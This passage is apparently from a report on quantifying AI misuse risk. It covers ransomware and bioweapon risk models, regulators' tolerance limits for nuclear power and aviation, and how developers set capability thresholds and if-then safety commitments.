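The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The ranges in the table do not include this disagreement, so they understate the uncertainty.

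The AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. These reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers, because Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so lowered the average.

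The estimates without AI have some outside support. If other ransomware criminals earned as much as those in the model, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The estimated effect of AI can't be checked in a similar way, because no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Some of the links between benchmarks and attack steps are also weak. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench for that step because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

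### Worms and biological weapons

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, starts from a single capability instead of a benchmark. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The main obstacle to building a very destructive worm is finding a way to break into widely used software without anyone having to click on anything. The paper divides the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It draws on past cases and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters.

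If AI made this capability widely available, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Expected annual damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are conditional, so a decision-maker would still need to know how likely AI is to make the capability widely available.

Righetti (2025) also tries to convert capability test results into estimates of risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Murray and colleagues describe the kind of question involved, such as how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) divide a biological attack into research,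 procurement, building and deployment, and propose a score meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident.

Biological risks are harder to quantify than ransomware because there are few past attacks to learn from. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates of their likelihood depend on many assumptions and that experts have heavily contested them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that laboratory work relies on practical skills that people rarely write down. A model's answers to written questions may therefore reveal little about whether a novice could carry out the work.

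Uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI, provide more direct evidence. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for hacking. Such studies could replace some of the guesses about how much AI helps, but they are expensive and cover only existing models, and researchers cannot realistically recruit a hostile state's best hackers.

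### How uncertainty multiplies

All these models multiply uncertain factors. In the hospital example, suppose the error rate is one in 1,000 but the hospital knows each of the other three factors only to within a factor of ten.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses per year | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of errors that pharmacists miss | 1% | 10% |
| Share of missed errors that cause serious injury | 3% | 30% |

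The low values give 30,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.009 serious injuries a year, or about one a century. The high values give 300,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 9 a year. The result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 because three of the four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten.

If the three factors were independent, they would rarely all be at the same extreme. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 54-fold (10 to the power of √3). But the factors may rise together. A busier hospital might ask the chatbot more questions and give its pharmacists less time to check the answers. Similarly, AI that makes ransomware more successful could attract more criminals. In SaferAI's results for the models of October 2025, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the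 5th.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Ziosi and colleagues repeat a common warning that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The figure of $102 million a year could easily do this, because one of its inputs is the average ransom payment, and security companies have published averages as far apart as $550,000 and $3.9 million.

Reporting a range helps, but it covers only the uncertainty that the model includes. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that step-by-step models can hide the most important disagreements. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps. For example, high profits may attract more attackers and heavy losses may lead companies to improve their defences, but SaferAI's model captures neither well. The commenter would rather ask experts directly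 about the total damage.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total does not show where the risk comes from. They acknowledged that they had not yet compared the two approaches. The step-by-step method is therefore arguably easier to inspect, but there is not yet good evidence that it is more accurate.

The main argument for estimating risk in numbers is that decisions made without them still rest on the same guesses about probability and severity. A company that releases a model has assumed something about how many people will misuse it and how much damage they will do, even if nobody wrote the assumption down. Murray and colleagues add that a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a developer says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome fits, whereas people can compare a predicted tenfold increase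 with the next year's losses.

The history of nuclear power gives this argument some support, because it shows that a study can identify important causes of risk even if it is wrong about the total. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilistic methods in reactor safety. Critics attacked its estimates, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the study had correctly found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such faults.

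AI developers may not benefit as much, because criminals, unlike pumps and valves, change their behaviour to defeat safety systems, and a new AI model can make last year's estimates obsolete. SaferAI's rankings also depend partly on the quirks of its simulated experts. The case for writing down assumptions is strong, much stronger than the case for relying on the resulting total.

For instance, a government might decide to tolerate up to $500 million a year in damage from ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI's most likely value for the AI models of October 2025 is $103 million, well below that limit, but its 95th percentile is more than three times the limit. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends on how sure the government wants to be that the damage will stay below the limit. The government has to choose that level of certainty itself, because the risk model doesn't provide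 it.

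## Risk tolerance and why none is settled for general-purpose AI

Setting a risk tolerance means weighing the possible harm against what people gain by taking the risk. Ziosi and colleagues, following the main risk management standards, place this choice at the planning stage, before anyone looks for hazards. The order matters because a company that sees its test results first can choose a limit its model already meets.

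It also matters whose tolerance counts. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report both define risk tolerance as the level of risk that an organisation is willing to take on. For a chemical plant, this definition covers the owner's tolerance but not that of the family next door, which may be very different.

The standards that Ziosi and colleagues compare differ in a similar way. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. An AI company could follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still give little weight to criminals using its model to defraud strangers, if the victims were unlikely to sue.

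### Britain's three regions of risk

Britain's limits for nuclear risk grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. His 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE (1988) did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

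The revised version divided risk into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants and other major hazard sites, is based on the same regions.

- *Unacceptable*: the operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances.
- *Tolerable if ALARP*: the operator may continue only if it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
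- *Broadly acceptable*: the risk is so small that the regulator doesn't usually ask for further reductions, though ordinary precautions still apply.

HSE set the highest tolerable annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near a new nuclear power station. It considered a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for everyone.

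HSE chose these figures by comparing them with risks people already ran. At the time, 1 in 1,000 was about the annual risk of death in the most dangerous jobs, and 1 in 10,000 was about the risk of dying on the roads. HSE also had to judge how much less risk a plant should impose on its neighbours than on its workers.

These limits apply to one person, however many others face the same risk. At an annual risk of 1 in 50,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.0002 a year if a plant exposes ten people and 20 a year if it exposes a million, yet every individual is within the limit in both cases. Regulators therefore have separate figures for accidents that kill many people. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over from HSE at nuclear sites, has an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, and a long-term objective of 1 in 10 million.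 ONR (2017) publishes its numerical targets in its guide to regulatory decisions, so outsiders can see what it expects of an operator.

HSE later extended the three regions to other industries. It received more than 150 responses to its draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE reported that most were favourable and that nobody identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

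Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* reports that the nuclear regulator renamed its numerical "Basic Safety Limits" as "Basic Safety Levels" in its new principles. Except where the law sets a limit, these became targets for operators to meet as far as reasonably practicable. The principles are still open to argument, and a newer version, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), went out for consultation.

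### How ALARP weighs cost against risk

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" for their employees and everyone else. ONR describes this as a goal-based duty, which usually leaves the employer free to choose how to meet it. A court had already explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a roadway collapse. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The law can therefore require a precaution that costs more than its benefits.

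Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in an accident there in any year (all figures here are made up). This risk is in the tolerable region, so the operator has to consider further safeguards. One option is a second shut-off valve, which would halve the risk for the plant's remaining 30 years.

1. Without the valve, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.02 a year.
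2. The valve would prevent half of these, or 0.01 a year, which comes to 0.3 deaths over 30 years.
3. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is 0.3 × £2 million = £600,000.
4. If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the operator has to spend up to £1.8 million.

The operator must fit the valve if it costs £1 million, even though that is more than the benefit, but can refuse if it costs £5 million. If each resident's risk were 1 in 5,000, the plant would be in the unacceptable region, and the operator would have to reduce the risk or close, whatever the cost. If the risk were 1 in 2 million, the regulator would not normally ask for the calculation.

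The multiplier of three is a judgement. In evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, the nuclear inspectorate suggested two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. With a multiplier of ten, the operator would have to buy the £5 million valve as well.

British regulators start with recognised good practice, then use such calculations to decide what more an operator should do. If similar plants all have a second valve, an operator without one needs a good reason. ALARP is therefore harder to apply to general-purpose AI, where developers have few long-established practices for comparison.

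Britain applied the same framework to rocket launches despite its short domestic record. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, a tolerable risk becomes acceptable only when the applicant clearly demonstrates that doing more to reduce it is not reasonably practicable. But the regulator could draw on other countries' decades of experience launching rockets.

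### American reactors and airliners

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide how safe a reactor should be. The commission held public workshops, published draft goals in 1982, tried them out and adopted a final version in 1986. The qualitative goals are that nobody should bear a significant additional risk from a nuclear plant, and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

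The commission also gave two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If an American's annual risk of accidental death is 1 in 2,000, the first objective limits the annual risk from a reactor accident to 1 in 2 million. The commission meant these goals to guide its regulations and did not require each plant to meet them.

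Aviation regulators set a target for each way an aircraft's systems can fail. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, this means less than about once in a billion flight hours.

The figure comes from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident in every million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them:

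1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. At the target rate, any particular catastrophic failure would be expected to occur 0.09 times across the whole fleet in those hours. Regulators also require that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

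| | Level of risk | Who set it | Public process |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 a year as the upper limit for a member of the public, 1 in a million as broadly acceptable | HSE | Public inquiry, published guidelines and comments |
| US nuclear power | 0.1% of people's existing risk of accidental death, and 0.1% of their existing risk of fatal cancer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Workshops, a published draft and a trial period |
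| Airliners | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | FAA and European regulators | Proposed rules and public comment, with the number in guidance |

Nuclear power stations operated for decades before regulators set numerical limits on their risk. Britain's Calder Hall power station opened in 1956, more than thirty years before HSE published its limits, and the first US commercial reactor began operating in 1957. For most of that time, regulators relied on engineering rules and their own judgement. The lack of an agreed limit for general-purpose AI is therefore not unusual, but nuclear regulators could refuse a licence long before they had numerical limits.

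### Tolerance in the three editions

The Interim Report of May 2024 already included the idea of risk tolerance, though its section on risk management did not use the phrase. It left policymakers to balance AI's opportunities and risks, and to judge how much caution to show when the evidence is ambiguous. It also credited the nuclear industry's numerical limits with letting "a publicly accountable body" define acceptable risk in a way that outsiders can understand.

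In a footnote, Bengio gave the example of nuclear operators, who have to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. The footnote gives no time period, which matters because a chance of one in a million each year adds up to about 1 in 25,000 over 40 years. Nuclear regulators usually state such limits per reactor per year.

The 2025 edition is more direct about who chooses the level of risk tolerance. Bengio wrote that the choice is "often left up to AI developers and deployers", though policymakers can offer guidance and restrict unacceptable risks. He repeated the point about accountable public bodies and also applied it to unacceptable risk. He wrote that "there is no single correct answer" on whether to regulate the release of model weights, because governments with different priorities will weigh the risks and benefits differently.

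By 2026, Bengio and colleagues described tolerances as "often set implicitly through company policies and practices". The word "implicitly" adds to the 2025 account. Outsiders can dispute a tolerance that a company publishes, but they have to infer an implicit one from the models it releases, usually without knowing what risks it expected.

The 2026 edition calls the acceptable level of risk "a key question" and says that appropriate thresholds are especially hard to set for risks with wide effects on society. It adds that acceptable thresholds may vary across regions, because institutions, cultures and politics differ. The Interim Report hinted at this in a foreword by Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister, who hoped for measures that would suit both developed and developing countries.

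The 2026 section on risk management practices leaves out the passage about accountable public bodies, along with most of the material on other industries.

### How well the obstacles explain the gap

The three reports describe several obstacles to managing AI risk that might also explain why no society has settled on a tolerance for it. Other writers add the problem of fairness. The nuclear and aviation cases show which of these obstacles are serious.

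The 2025 edition points out that experts disagree about how likely and how severe AI harms are. Experts also disagreed about reactors, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals seven years after partly rejecting its own first major risk study. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Britain's three regions apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk.

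Uncertainty is a greater problem when a regulator wants to check whether a company has met the standard. SaferAI's most likely value for annual ransomware damage to smaller companies was $103 million, and the low end of its range was $8.8 million. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a tenth of this damage and cost $5 million a year. At the most likely value, it would prevent $10.3 million of damage, and ALARP would clearly require it. At the low end, it would prevent $0.88 million, almost six times less than it cost, so a company could refuse it under a multiplier of three.

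Another obstacle is that general-purpose AI has no fixed set of uses, which the reports describe mainly as a problem for testing. But a risk tolerance does not have to depend on use. HSE's upper limit on risk to the public covered any large industrial plant, whatever it made. A government could similarly limit the annual risk of death from AI without listing all its uses.

It would then have to divide that total among developers, models and the companies that build products on them. Aviation regulators could divide their total by 100 because they had a rough idea of how many catastrophic failures an airliner might have. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The number of users also matters. If a billion people used a chatbot and each had a one in a million chance per year of being killed by it, each person's risk would be at the broadly acceptable level, but the expected toll would be 1,000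 deaths a year.

Many AI harms fall on people who never chose to use the system, and the 2026 edition warns that companies have too little incentive to prevent them. This is a reason to set risk tolerance publicly, as nuclear regulators do because plants endanger their neighbours. The 2025 edition also cites early commercial aviation as a warning, because airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive.

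Risk tolerance is harder to settle when harm crosses borders. An AI model developed in one country can injure people in another, whose government had no say in its release. Aviation partly addresses this problem through the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, under which countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if these meet shared minimum standards, and can refuse aircraft that fall short. A government can still choose a risk tolerance for AI, but it will struggle to enforce it alone because it has much less control over model weights that anyone can download than over aircraft.

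The Interim Report and the 2025 edition also raise the question of whose safety counts. Nuclear regulators had to answer it, and the American safety goals protect an average person close to the plant, whereas British assessments look at the person most at risk. Both choices are public and specific enough for others to criticise.

Nuclear regulators mainly count deaths, which are easier to agree on than biased or misleading answers. Bengio doubted that bias and misinformation could be quantified. A government could start with deaths and financial losses, as long as it didn't treat the harms it left out as acceptable.

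Fairness comes up more in the wider literature on risk than in the three reports. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr (1969) estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that society may want to control risks it considers unfair, even though it must always weigh safety against the benefits people would give up for it.

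The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allowed workers ten times as much risk as the public. A regulator could similarly distinguish between someone who uses a chatbot and someone who receives a scam email written with one. The unfair division of risks and benefits is therefore a reason to set more than one risk tolerance rather than none.

The most convincing explanation for the lack of a settled risk tolerance for general-purpose AI is that no body has both the authority and the duty to set one. HSE, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA could each back their standards with legal powers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify how much risk from such a model is acceptable. Regional differences don't explain the lack of a tolerance well, because Britain and the United States expressed their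 nuclear limits in quite different ways and neither had to wait for the other to agree.

### What people would accept

Layfield wanted public opinion to shape the limits, but it is hard to find out what level of risk people would accept. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, but the survey didn't measure what chance they would accept.

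This 5% is a forecast and doesn't measure how much risk the researchers would accept. About two-thirds of those surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. Some of them may find that risk acceptable, while others may want development to stop until the chance is much lower.

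In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked about acceptance directly. They surveyed 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses. For each of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, motor vehicles and skiing, participants judged whether the current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

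The researchers defined an acceptable level of risk as one that was good enough, meaning that making the activity safer would not be worth the cost. This is close to ALARP, except that ALARP gives extra weight to safety. Participants thought most of the activities were too risky, which suggests people do not necessarily accept a risk just because they live with it. That is a problem for regulators who base their limits on existing risks, as HSE did with road deaths.

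The sample was small and unrepresentative, and AI was not on the list. But this wording would suit a survey about AI better than asking people for a probability would. Few people can say whether they would accept a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a disaster, and their answer might depend on whether the interviewer mentioned the benefits.

### Arguments over setting a tolerance

Some people may see no need for a new decision, because existing law already implies a tolerance. The EU bans certain uses of AI outright, and someone who suffers harm can sue in many countries. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand even expressed carelessness as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution when

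B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The chemical plant's £1 million valve would fail this test, because its expected benefit was only £600,000. ALARP would still require it, so two legal standards can imply different tolerances for the same plant.

Negligence law is also a poor substitute for a limit set in advance. A court normally decides after someone has suffered harm, and the 2026 edition notes that AI harms can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice. If a disaster cost more than the developer was worth, no judgment could make the developer pay in full. The law may well be enough for small, frequent harms with a clear cause, where these problems matter least.

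A more demanding position is that AI should meet the standards of other dangerous industries. If the researchers' median estimate of 5% were spread evenly over a century, the annual chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would be 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times ONR's upper level for an accident that kills 100 people. The comparison is rough, because the survey collected opinions about a whole technology, while ONR's figure applies to calculated risks at one site. But even if the researchers' estimate were 50 times too high, the risk would only just meet a standard meant for much smaller disasters.

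But people who think it is too early to set a number can point to how unreliable the estimates are. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) took a middle position in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They recommended that companies define how much risk is acceptable but, for now, base decisions mainly on what their models can do, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. They also thought that regulators should ultimately set the limits.

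The history of nuclear regulation supports setting a provisional figure for tolerable risk. Regulators in Britain and the United States published their first numbers as drafts or for comment, and British regulators have revised theirs several times. A company could meet a badly chosen number on paper and then resist further safeguards. The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") reduces this danger, because an operator below the upper limit still has to justify not reducing the risk further.

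A more permissive view is that broad access to AI is valuable enough to justify some harm. Societies already accept this trade-off with cars, which kill many people every year. Çıtak reported in *Sam Altman* (2025) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology". In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he warned against a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say.

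Expecting harm is different from judging it worthwhile, and neither remark specifies how much harm would be too much. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman did rule out some uses entirely, such as helping people build bioweapons. He said that philosophers and ethicists had advised OpenAI on how its models should behave, but that he and the board made the final decisions. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. He wanted the rules to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", although he and the board would still decide what that average was.

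British regulators also accept some harm for the sake of benefits, so the case for broad access is compatible with their approach. But under ALARP, a company would have to show that it could not reasonably offer the same access with less harm, and a regulator could disagree.

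## Thresholds that trigger action

A risk tolerance has no effect until someone turns it into a rule about a particular model. For general-purpose AI, the rule is usually a threshold, which is a level set in advance at which the developer must take extra measures. Developers and governments have set thresholds for what a model can do and for the computing power used to train it, and some researchers want them to set thresholds for risk itself. Some also draw red lines, which forbid something.

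### What each threshold measures

A compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which extra duties apply. A developer can calculate a model's total before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to notify the government about models above 10²⁶.

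In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio described compute as easy to measure, relevant to many risks and known long before any harm occurs, but as an unreliable proxy for risk. A model trained on virology papers may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on a vast amount of video. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer examination.

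Compute thresholds have become less reliable as developers have found ways to improve models after their initial training. One such method is inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Bengio and colleagues found that it produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. A customer who runs it with a hundred times more computing power per answer may get it to solve problems that it previously couldn't, but the training total stays the same. A regulator could try to count the extra computing as well, but nobody knows that figure in advance, because each customer decides how much to pay for. More training still makes models more capable, so a compute threshold remains a reasonable first filter,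 but it can't show that a model below it is safe.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that stands in for a level of risk and triggers predetermined safeguards. A developer can check it only once there is a model to test, though this can be an unfinished version during training. Ability is a better guide to harm than computing power, but Bengio cautioned in the 2025 edition that a capability assessment "is not a full risk assessment". If two models are equally capable in virology, one that anyone can download probably poses more risk than one that only vetted scientists can use.

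A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk that triggers action when exceeded, like the British limits for nuclear power. It refers directly to the harm people care about, but to apply it, a developer needs an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is, and existing estimates for AI are very uncertain.

Red lines can refer to an ability, an impact or a type of use. A developer that reaches a capability threshold can usually continue once it has added safeguards, but one that reaches a red line cannot. Under its framework, for example, Meta does not release models it rates as high risk and stops developing those it rates as critical, so both levels work much like red lines. Bengio and colleagues note that red lines are hard to agree on and enforce.

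| | What it measures | When a developer can know | How well it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Before training | Poorly |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | During and after training | Better, but it leaves out who uses the model and how well society can defend itself |
| Risk threshold | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Once someone has estimated both | Directly, if the estimate is sound |
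| Red line | A forbidden ability, impact or use | At the planning stage for a use, after testing for an ability | Depends on what it forbids |

### An if-then commitment, step by step

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. Most developers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks rely on such promises, and the threshold is usually a capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Developers' procedures differ, but a full if-then commitment for this threshold would work as follows.

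1. *Early-warning test.* The developer gives the model quick, cheap tests, such as written questions about handling viruses. Google DeepMind calls the score that prompts a closer look an "alert threshold".
2. *Safety buffer.* The developer sets the alert some way below the level it is worried about, because the model may improve before the next test and the testers may not have seen its best performance. Suppose a score of 80 would suggest the dangerous ability, and scores have risen by up to 15 points between tests (both figures are made up). The alert should then be at 65 or lower.
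3. *Threshold.* After an alert, the developer carries out slower and more realistic studies, such as watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. It then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or might have.
4. *Required safeguards.* Anthropic's safeguards at this level include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also offers bug bounties for ways around the filters and protects the model's weights against theft.
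5. *Check of residual risk.* Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards have been applied. The developer attacks its own safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add more safeguards or hold the model back.

For the last step, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Whether doubling the likelihood would count as significant depends on how likely the catastrophe already was and how much risk is tolerable.

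### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to make this choice explicit. Someone first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then use a risk model, such as an event tree, to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold, and this level becomes the capability threshold.

Suppose a government wants to limit the annual chance of a successful biological attack by a small group. All the figures here are made up. Experts think that without help from AI there would be 5 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success:

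5 × 1/100,000 = 1/20,000 a year

If the government's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, each attempt can have a chance of at most 1/10,000 ÷ 5, or 1 in 50,000, which is twice the original chance. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, each attempt can have a chance of at most 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the original.

The developer still has to convert this into something it can test. Suppose 2 in 100 novices can complete a crucial laboratory task without AI, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises in proportion to that share.

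| Limit on successful attacks | Chance allowed per attempt | Increase allowed | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times | The model enables 4 in 100 novices to do the work |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 | 20 times | The model enables 40 in 100 novices to do the work |

The choice of tolerance changes the threshold tenfold, even though the evidence about the attackers and the model is the same. A company that sets its threshold at 40 novices in 100 therefore accepts ten times as much risk as one that sets it at 4, even if neither company wrote down a limit.

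The same arithmetic shows how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose a model would make an attack twenty times more likely to succeed, but its safeguards prevent 95% of would-be attackers from getting any help. The average increase is then:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times

This is just within the stricter limit. If the safeguards stopped only 90% of attackers, the increase would be 2.9 times, and the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. The November 2025 Key Update reported that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. At that rate the increase would be 10.5 times, far above the stricter limit but well within the looser one.

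The result also depends on assumptions unrelated to the model's ability, such as how many groups attempt an attack. If AI encouraged five more groups to try each year, the total risk would reach 1 in 10,000 even if no attempt became more likely to succeed. The limit also needs a defined scope. Biological attacks are only one way AI could cause a disaster, so their limit should be only part of the limit for all AI-caused disasters. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit covering twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but could exclude a weapon that takes several years to develop.

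A threshold also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. Many companies and researchers prefer to judge marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If the baseline moves with every release, the total risk allowed can rise. If four successive models each made an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last, the chance of success would roughly double, though no single increase would look alarming.

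Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They point out that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, since a developer that sets its limits for hacking and biology separately might tolerate ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without realising it. The developer could compare the two limits if it stated both in expected deaths or dollars.

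A risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wanted to release its model could reduce the assumed number of attempts from 5 to 3, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning the stages of an attack to separate assessors, so that one estimates AI's effect on obtaining a virus and another estimates its effect on releasing the virus. No single assessor could then easily manipulate the overall estimate. Koessler and colleagues would still treat that estimate as only one of several considerations when setting a capability threshold.

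### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio cites the companies' documents on Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies reported tightening security, restricting use of the models and monitoring it in real time.

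These companies treated an inconclusive test as enough reason to apply safeguards, which is the most encouraging thing about the episode. If a developer waited for proof of danger, people would be using the model while it finished its slowest studies.

The episode is much weaker evidence that the safeguards reduced harm. In the invented example above, the chance of a successful attack was 1 in 20,000 a year. Even if AI increased that chance twentyfold, the probability of a year without a successful attack would be 99.9%. Such a year is therefore almost no evidence about whether the safeguards worked or were needed.

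Anthropic (2026) later reported that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

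The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty made the case hard to argue. "We cannot rule it out" may be enough reason for one company to add a filter, though it is less likely to convince a competitor to delay a product.

### The revisions of 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the International AI Safety Report published a summary of it, and had revised the new policy four times by July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

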